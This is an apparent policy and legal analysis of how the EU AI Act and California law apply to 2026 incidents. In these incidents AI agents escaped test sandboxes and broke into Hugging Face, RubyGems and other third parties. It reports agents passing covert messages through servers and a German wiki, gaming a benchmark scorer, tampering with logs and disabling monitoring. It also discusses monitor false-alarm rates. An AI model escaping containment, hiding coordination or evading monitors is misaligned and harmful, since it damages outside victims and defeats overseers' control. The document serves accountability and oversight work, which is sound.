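Anthropic and OpenAI could choose when to warn governments about the weaknesses in cryptography, but they may have been required to report four other events of 2026. In those events, their AI agents (models that use software tools and act with little human direction) entered or took over third parties' computers. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty covers models still in testing, and some of the four events may not count as serious incidents.

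### Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them in "sandboxes" (isolated virtual computers) and gave many of them no internet access and no way to contact each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents in separate runs began using this server as a message board, and some found a way through it to the internet.

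One OpenAI team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. But when the server broke down on 4 July, the leaders who handled it did not understand what the agents had been doing. Their staff fixed the faults they knew about, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The tests measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a task started looking for the answer on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used exposed login details and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

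Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it told the public that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

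In that announcement and its later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that an internal prototype, "never intended for public release", carried out most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, also took part. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but gives no date.

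### The German wiki and RubyGems

In September outside researchers revealed two earlier episodes that OpenAI had not made public. On 4 September a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, to pass messages to each other for about two months in the spring. The site had received about 20 edits in ten years, but the team found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

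OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and admitted that it had not disclosed it. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

News outlets contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which again cites Reuters, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but refused to say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both outlets cite the same Commission warning that incident reports are more than a "tick-box" exercise, so one may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. If a report exists, its date matters because the Act requires reports "without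 undue delay" and the agents had posted on the wiki months earlier.

RubyGems is a public registry of components for software written in the language Ruby. After an attack on the registry, its operator, Ruby Central, stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. On 11 September, independent researchers connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. It happened two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026).

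OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and public information, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The researchers also said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv does not report when OpenAI first learned what its agents had done on RubyGems.

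### Anthropic's model and three outside organisations

That same summer, one of Anthropic's recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews reporting. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed documents about the incident. The AI Office found them insufficient, as it did OpenAI's, and later sent both companies formal questions. The post's brief description does not include who noticed the access, when Anthropic knew, or whether it filed an incident report.

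| Case | Who discovered it | When the company knew | When the public knew | Formal report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | 20 July, with early signs in late May | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Yes, to the AI Office, date not stated |
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Weeks before 5 September, according to Reuters | 4 September from the researchers, 5 September from OpenAI | Accounts conflict |
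| RubyGems, May | Ruby Central saw the attack, and outside researchers linked it to OpenAI | Not stated | 11 September from the researchers | None by 18 September |
| Three organisations, summer | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic disclosed documents, date not stated | Not stated |

### What METR could examine

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, but three outsiders also examined it with the company's consent. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026.

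They found that about 1,200 agents had used the forbidden message board, though all were supposed to be working alone. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the false answers, and even tried to tamper with logs (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI says much of this effort was wasted because its version of the scorer did not check how agents had found an answer. Agents believed it would because they had read the test's published code.

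METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. This assurance is useful and goes well beyond what a company's own safety report can offer. But OpenAI decided which period counted as the incident. Greenblatt gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web edition of the report (2026) lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. Neither period includes May, when the agents attacked RubyGems, or the spring months they spent on the German wiki. The public learned about both within three weeks of the report, from people with no access to OpenAI.

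According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would require researchers to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A company could reasonably hesitate to give outsiders that much access, since it would expose its training methods and use a lot of computing power. METR also sees a place for narrower inquiries, which can establish the basic facts sooner, but developers are not obliged to agree to either kind.

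### Testing the cases against the definition

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to grave harm to people, property or the environment, to irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

A failed attempt is therefore not a serious incident, and a successful break-in may not be one either. The Commission and the code of practice also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but neither can change the Act, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that a break-in alone does not meet the legal definition. That argument would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to make because both signed the code.

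The attack on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category well. Agents took control of servers, obtained passwords to other systems and accessed customers' data. The attack might also fall within the Act's own list if the five datasets contained personal data about Europeans, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. Nobody died, and Hugging Face recovered, so the other categories probably do not apply.

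Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its model to the breach on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. If the incident counted only as a breach of fundamental rights, the deadline was 4 August. Without the date of OpenAI's report, outsiders cannot tell whether it met either deadline.

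There is also a case for an earlier deadline. By 26 June agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own package server, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident about that server. If this was already a serious breach, and OpenAI had reason to suspect its agents, a report was due by 10 July. On that day the agents were collecting the login details they used against Hugging Face. The argument is weaker because the managers in charge did not yet understand the agents' role and the damage was inside OpenAI. But some of the company's staff had seen part of what was happening in May, and a firm should not be able to postpone a deadline just because its teams fail to talk to each other.

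The RubyGems incident is harder to classify. Closing the registry to new users for four days was a disruption, but a reversible one, and a registry of software components may not count as critical infrastructure. Whether it was a serious cybersecurity breach depends mainly on whether agents successfully exploited a flaw, which OpenAI and the researchers dispute. If they did, the five-day deadline very likely applied once OpenAI knew. If they only uploaded files through ordinary accounts, OpenAI could argue that they had abused a public service without breaking into it. Ruby Central's staff still had to remove malicious files, though the cost may not amount to "serious" harm to property.

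The wiki incident fits none of the categories well. Thousands of unwanted posts on a neglected website are a nuisance to its owner, but The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm. In Anthropic's case, the model's unauthorised access to three organisations sounds like a cybersecurity breach. How serious it was would depend on what the model accessed and did there.

### The exemption for research

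Even an event that meets the definition may fall outside the law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably removed the Hugging Face case from the reporting rules. The affected model was unreleased, the test was internal, and in his view the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market.

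Küsters called the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the law is most likely to miss the most dangerous experiments. He noted that in aviation, independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified aircraft. He wanted the Commission to explain how companies should report such events, in the code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism.

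Herbosch and Bastians (2026), by contrast, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty might not cover future incidents. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still disputed how far the Act reached.

The best reason to think the case was reportable is that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Küsters described only a single unreleased model. The exemption covers tests done "before" a company places a model on the EU market, so it does not cover later tests of that model. OpenAI might argue that the version it tested, which had weaker safeguards than the one customers get, was a different, unreleased model. That would be difficult to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything from the large pre-training run onwards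 as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Whether the Act covers the prototype is less clear. The exemption seems to fit it exactly. OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the prototype reassures the public and also helps the company's legal position, because the Commission reads the Act's early duties as covering models that a company intends to sell. Lawyers who want the Act to apply have three counterarguments.

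Article 55 could be read to cover incidents involving models that are not on the market. It places the reporting duty on the provider and does not say that the incident must involve a model on the market, and OpenAI was already the provider of several models with systemic risk. But this reading would make the exemption mean very little for large developers, all of which have some model on sale.

Lawyers could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" and the agents were acting in the real world when they reached Hugging Face's servers. However, the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. Applying the phrase to an accidental escape would stretch the definition considerably.

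The last reply comes from the Act's preamble, where lawmakers wrote that a model used only for a company's internal processes should be free of the duties on models if it does not affect individuals' rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This suggests they did not want a dangerous model to go unsupervised merely because its developer kept it in-house. A court can use a preamble to interpret an unclear article, but not to override a clear exemption.

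Küsters therefore seems right about a model that a company develops purely for research, and Herbosch seems right about the Hugging Face case as it occurred. OpenAI's decision to file a report does not settle the argument, because a company may report out of caution, and the code's signatories stated that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The facts that would decide each case

The result in the Hugging Face case depends on which models took part. If only the prototype had attacked the platform, OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office, although the victim, the stolen data and the danger to the public would have been the same. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had done it, OpenAI could hardly have argued for the exemption. Both were involved, so the AI Office would want to know what GPT-5.6 Sol itself did. Copying private data into a public dataset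 is a concrete harm that investigators can trace to a model on the market, so OpenAI could not easily call that model's role incidental.

| Case | Closest category and deadline | Was the model on the market? | Fact that would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | GPT-5.6 Sol yes, the prototype no | What GPT-5.6 Sol contributed |
| German wiki | None fits well | Not stated | Whether the agents bypassed any protection or damaged the site |
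| RubyGems | Serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days, if the agents exploited a flaw | Not stated | Whether the exploitation succeeded, and which model was involved |
| Three organisations | Serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | Not stated | What the model reached, and whether Anthropic already sold it |

The company holds almost all of this information. An outsider who finds thousands of strange posts on a website can sometimes tell which developer's agents wrote them, but usually not whether the agents ran on a released or an experimental model. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the models on the wiki were on the market. So a company that stays silent can rely on an exemption without having to show that it applies.

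The agents attacked RubyGems in May 2026 and Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. But the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, so a company that still had not reported one in September 2026 was arguably breaking the rules after the Commission had gained the power to fine it.

### Misbehaviour that harms nobody

The wiki case shows why a reporting duty triggered by harm can take effect too late. The agents' posts did little damage, and OpenAI could plausibly have treated them as a curiosity. But agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages on a system outside their task. Agents did the same on OpenAI's package server, and from there they broke into Hugging Face. If an official had known about the wiki in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, they could have asked OpenAI how well it isolated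 its agents.

The code's rule on near misses covers only a small part of this area. It applies through model reports, so it excludes a research prototype that behaves strangely but harms nobody and never reaches the market.

It would be a mistake to make companies report every oddity. OpenAI's agents performed enormous numbers of tasks, and models often cheat in trivial ways, such as copying an answer from a public website. A few dozen safety staff at the AI Office could not read all those reports. The duty to report could instead depend on what the agent did, regardless of the damage. A company might have to report whenever an agent leaves the computers it has permission to use or hides its activity from the people supervising it. All four of the 2026 cases would probably meet the first test. Lawmakers would still have to define "permission" carefully, since agents with internet access routinely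 visit other people's websites.

### Incidents the company does not notice

If a provider doesn't notice an incident, it has nothing to report, and the code's deadlines never start. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until ten days after the attack began, and Hugging Face had stopped it by then. Outside researchers discovered the wiki and linked OpenAI to the RubyGems incident. The AI Office did not find any of these three cases itself.

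OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

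Küsters is sceptical that monitoring will solve the problem. Investigators can easily recognise a guilty line of reasoning once they know which run to read, he argues, but a live system has to find it among millions. Suppose a company runs a million tasks and agents misbehave seriously in 100 of them. A monitor that catches all 100, and wrongly flags only one in every thousand of the rest, would produce about 1,000 false alarms:

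100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9 percent of the monitor's alerts would be real. OpenAI also had the benefit of hindsight, since it made its estimate after studying this incident closely. Even so, a company of OpenAI's size can manage to investigate 1,100 alerts from a million runs, and agents sometimes stated openly that their actions were unauthorised. The objection is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone, but it does not justify leaving the monitors off.

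A reporting duty could also do more to reward developers that look for incidents. Under the present rules, a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, file more reports and attract more questions than one that monitors them poorly. The code's requirement to search outside sources for incidents would have led OpenAI to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, but probably not to a German wiki with very few readers.

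### OpenAI's disclosure standard

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said the industry had no agreed rules on when to make such events public. The company wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing misalignment incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. In a misalignment incident, a model acts against the goals or instructions of the people responsible for it.

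On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. It also published six reports on incidents involving its models in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for OpenAI staff to report safety problems.

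This standard is broader than the AI Act in one important respect, because OpenAI chose to report "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, which can include behaviour that hurts no one. The framework could therefore cover another incident like the wiki one. The reports are also public, whereas the AI Office may keep an incident report confidential. But OpenAI decides what is concerning enough to publish, and no authority can fine it for leaving something out. OpenAI is also the only developer that follows the framework, which will make it look worse than its competitors.

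OpenAI has separate rules for events that it must report by law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a part on reporting "critical safety incidents", the term California uses in SB 53, to outside bodies. An event such as RubyGems could go unreported under both documents if OpenAI considers it too minor for a legal report and is too unsure of the facts to publish a voluntary one.

### California's lawsuit

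On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in a San Francisco court. He accuses OpenAI of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal claims, neither specific to AI. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the community shares.

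On safeguards, California claims that OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's own account partly supports the claim, since the company admits that staff saw agents reaching the internet in May and that it left its monitors off during the tests. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

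Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the company told his staff about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in tests, while it had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of the acknowledged incidents.

That gap would not by itself prove deception, because a company that publishes some incidents has not lied about the others unless it led people to believe the list was complete or made safety promises that the hidden incidents showed to be false. Bonta argues that OpenAI made such promises. The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the state must show that experiments inside a private company threatened the public as a whole, and the known victims so far are a handful of websites and software services.

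OpenAI answered that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit unfairly singled it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had added since July. Anthropic's case lends some support to the claim that other developers had the same problem. But that is a better reason to sue more companies than to drop this lawsuit, and it would not excuse any false statement OpenAI made.

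The possible penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be trivial for a company of this size:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts can count violations in other ways, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for many thousands of separate communications that misleadingly marketed pelvic implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for binding orders that would make the company change how it tests its models, which the duty to report an incident cannot do.

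## The first demands under the AI Act, August to December 2026

While California took OpenAI to court, the European Commission sent companies with the most capable models two sets of written demands for information about safety between August and October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the second set by early December. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. If it does, it will have to follow an untested procedure.

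### How far access to a model can go

The European Commission set out most of that procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Act already allowed the Commission to demand access to a model to test it. The regulation lists the forms this access can take, and the right-hand column below gives examples of how testers might use each one.

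| Form of access | What testers might do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model questions and score its answers |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model filters requests or restricts an agent |
| The model's weights (its parameters) | Run the model on their own computers, or retrain it to remove its safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether an agent can leave the computers it is supposed to stay on |
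| The system's state during use | Pause a model in the middle of a task, change what it has in memory and see how it reacts |
| Internal access, including everything employees can use | Work with versions and tools that customers never see |

Access to the hosting infrastructure might have mattered most in 2026. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server inside the company, so testers who only sent questions to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API would never have found the weak point.

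The wording allows for more than employee-level access, but the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Officials testing whether a chatbot gives advice on nerve agents, for example, would struggle to justify taking a copy of its parameters if an API connection to a version without safeguards would answer the question. The Commission must specify the components, technical means, conditions and deadline in its decision, and it may set a minimum speed. Without one, a provider could obey the order with a connection so slow that a test of 10,000 tasks would take months.

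The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that can read the test questions could train its model on them, or repair only the weaknesses the testers tried. But companies also use logs to detect theft and misuse. With the logs off, a provider might not notice an intruder using a tester's password to copy the model, or an agent leaving its sandbox during a hacking test. OpenAI's agents got as far as they did partly because nobody was watching them. The Commission would therefore need to do its own monitoring whenever it had the provider's logging switched off, but the regulation doesn't expressly require this.

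### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, but it may appoint members of its scientific panel directly. In judging whether experts are independent, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts they have had with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months.

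These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility is probably unavoidable, since few organisations know how to test the most advanced models and many of those have worked for a developer. It also means an evaluator with a recent Google contract could examine an OpenAI model, provided the Commission had weighed the contract first.

The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. A provider that shows only good reason for doubt will probably have to accept the expert and raise the matter again in court.

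### Stopping a model before a case begins

The regulation also allows the Commission, before it opens proceedings, to order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

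The emergency power could save weeks in a crisis, because the Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk. But the Commission can use it only when there is a likely breach of the rules as well as a danger. If a provider had followed every rule and its model still helped attackers shut down hospitals, the Commission would have to rely on its power under the Act itself to withdraw the model.

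If an interim measure blocked a company's product launch, the company would have a respectable argument in court. In competition law and under the Digital Services Act, the power to order interim measures comes from the main legislation, but the AI Act has no such article. It requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine, and a company could argue that a power to block a product is neither. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it take the more drastic step of withdrawing a model. That reply may well succeed, but the Commission would take a risk by relying on the new power in its first big case.

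### The requests of August

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described two groups of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The first group of requests concerned safety and security, and went to some developers of "the most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. This fits the Commission's preference for informal dialogue. A company may therefore have received a request because it had told the AI Office less than its competitors had, and not necessarily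 because it was under suspicion.

The requests covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them. In October, according to Constantin, Virkkunen added that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **Outside evaluators.** Companies had to explain how much access they give external testers and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
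- **Monitoring of use.** The Commission asked how developers watch what people do with a model after its release.

These questions concern practices that outsiders had found hard to check. For example, developers had published only partial accounts of what their testers could see, and some never stated how much time the testers had. A company that receives a formal request must answer or risk a fine, and officials can compare its answers with those of other companies.

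The Commission sent the second group of requests, which concerned copyright, to more than 30 companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, and the Commission wrote to companies that had not done so or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. We cannot infer from these requests how closely the Commission is examining systemic risk, because most of the companies that must publish a data summary are too small to have the heavier safety duties.

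*More than 30 AI companies were covered* called the Commission's requests "inspections", although the AI Act does not allow it to inspect the offices of model providers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that these were requests for information and that the dialogue with companies continued. The Commission confirmed that it had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not disclose whether they were among the 30.

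Nothing in the Act requires the Commission to send a second request before fining a company for ignoring the first. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that such a refusal is "finable on its own". Euractiv described a more gradual procedure, in which the Commission can fine a company only after sending a second request. Officials may well proceed this way in practice.

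### The questions about escaped agents

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic the second set of safety questions, about the summer's break-ins. Anthropic had announced on 31 July, two days before the Commission's power to fine took effect, that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Both companies then voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

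The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, summarises the questions. The Commission asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, including whether any had affected the EU, and about what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

The question about every instance is the broadest, because it is not limited to incidents that harmed someone. It should therefore reveal cases like the German wiki, which no reporting duty clearly covered. According to California's complaint, OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents for that state's investigators. If it counted the same way for the AI Office, the office now has a list of that many. Because the question was factual, OpenAI could not refuse to answer on the ground that the facts might help prove a breach.

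The question about effects in the EU matters because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. If an agent attacked only American companies, a defence lawyer would argue that the Commission had no reason to get involved. OpenAI's agents had used a German website for two months, so OpenAI cannot answer that the EU was unaffected.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that a Commission spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Neither company responded immediately to Bloomberg's questions.

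The sources also suggested that the Commission might deal with the Act's research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, Stanciuc reported. Lawyers had argued mostly about whether the companies had to report the incidents. The duty to assess risk suits these cases better, because the Act expressly extends it to risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption might still protect OpenAI's experimental prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and OpenAI would have trouble explaining why its risk assessment for that model had overlooked what the model might do on the company's own test servers.

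On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her officials were preparing questions under those rules at the time, so she could hardly have said otherwise in public. Only a court can settle whether the law reaches this far.

### Requests, proceedings and findings

News reports often say the Commission is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. This is accurate in the ordinary sense of the word, but "investigating" can refer to very different stages of a case.

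| Stage | What it means | OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission wants facts and may not suspect anyone of a breach | Sent in October, replies under assessment |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission is considering a fine | Not open, possible in December or January |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the company which rules it appears to have broken | None |
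| Final decision | The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case | None |

The Commission can use all its other powers without opening proceedings. It could therefore test a model, or ask a company to change its safeguards, while the second row of the table was still marked "not open". Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

### One company's path from a question to a fine

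A hypothetical American developer has a turnover of €4 billion and one model with systemic risk on the EU market. In January 2027 the Commission asks the developer whether agents in its tests can reach the internet, and gives it three weeks to answer.

The company can request more time if it asks before the deadline and gives reasons. It can mark trade secrets, and it can decline to answer a question that would force it to admit a breach. It should avoid sending its answer at the last minute, because a digital document counts as received only on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. A file that does not open or contains a virus does not count as received, although the Commission must give the sender a chance to fix it.

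The company replies that its agents have no internet access. In March a former employee uses the Commission's whistleblower tool to send logs suggesting that they do. After consulting the AI Board, the Commission decides to evaluate the model and demands access to the servers where the company runs its tests. The company can object to the outside experts. It also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the testers get access while the case continues unless the judges grant a temporary stay.

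They find that agents can leave the sandbox through a forgotten server. The company can now offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. The Commission can also request specific changes, normally after giving the company at least ten working days to comment. In this example, however, the company disputes the test results and changes nothing, so the Commission opens proceedings.

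The Commission next issues its preliminary findings, in which it accuses the company of giving a misleading answer in January and of failing to protect its model and servers. The company can now see part of the Commission's file for the first time. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance may read the full file, and they may not share what they read with the company. The engineers who built the sandbox could best spot a mistake in the testers' work, but they will probably never see all the evidence.

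If the findings arrive on 1 March 2028, the company has until at least 22 March to respond, because the minimum period is 21 days. Its written reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. A large company can manage that in three weeks, but a small developer with one in-house lawyer would probably need to request an extension.

The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine or close the case. Both accusations carry the same maximum:

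3% × €4 billion = €120 million

The company can appeal against a fine to the EU courts. If the Commission closes the case instead, it can reopen it, for example if its decision relied on misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, the day it stops. A request for information, a demand for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The absolute limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission could therefore fine the company for the misleading answer of January 2027 as late as January 2037 if it kept taking such steps. By then the model would be long obsolete, so a fine could only punish the company and deter others.

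### Whether the rules discourage candour

Documents given voluntarily to the Commission can end up in the case file. Under the regulation, anyone who supplies them agrees that the Commission may grant access to them in line with its rules on file access. That access goes to the accused company and its outside advisers, who may use the documents only in that case and in related court proceedings.

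An accused company therefore has more reason to worry that the Commission may use its documents against it than that the documents will be disclosed. A formal request cannot force a company to admit a breach, but an engineer's frank memo or a voluntary letter stating "we should have told you in May" may contain such an admission. Competition law gives immunity from fines to the first cartel member to confess. The AI Act has no comparable programme, although the Commission can take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

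Large developers were already guarded before this regulation existed, so it cannot have caused their caution. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that large developers had been hesitant to share information, even the mandatory data summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). A company also gains little by staying silent about something the Commission already knows, because the Commission can follow up with a formal request, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

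The rule is more likely to discourage other witnesses. A security firm, rival developer or business customer that wants to tell the AI Office about a dangerous model must accept that the provider's lawyers may read what it sends. The Commission can black out secrets and, in exceptional cases, withhold a document. The Act lets it question only the provider, so it cannot compel these witnesses to answer. Because it depends on them to volunteer information, it would be wise to explain early how it will protect them.

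### Thirty-six people

Days before the new powers took effect, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that would use them, fewer than the 40 safety staff Pisonero Hernández reported. The EU was expanding the office at the end of July, according to Fortune.

If ten companies owe the heavier duties, the midpoint of the code drafters' estimate, 36 officials amount to fewer than four for each company:

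36 ÷ 10 = 3.6

Those few people have to read the company's model reports and incident reports, hold dialogues with its staff, check its answers to formal requests, and perhaps test its model. If OpenAI has sent a list of more than 80 incidents, an official who spent two working days on each would need about eight months to review it. The office can send questions much faster than it can examine the replies, which may partly explain why the Commission was still assessing them in December.

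The Digital Omnibus may add to the AI Office's workload by giving it many more products to supervise. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the Office supervise AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The same officials could then trace a fault from a model into a chatbot built on it.

Political pressure could limit enforcement as much as a lack of staff could. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under another law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, so fining one of them could lead to tariffs that cost European exporters far more than the Commission would collect.

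### What the scientific panel adds

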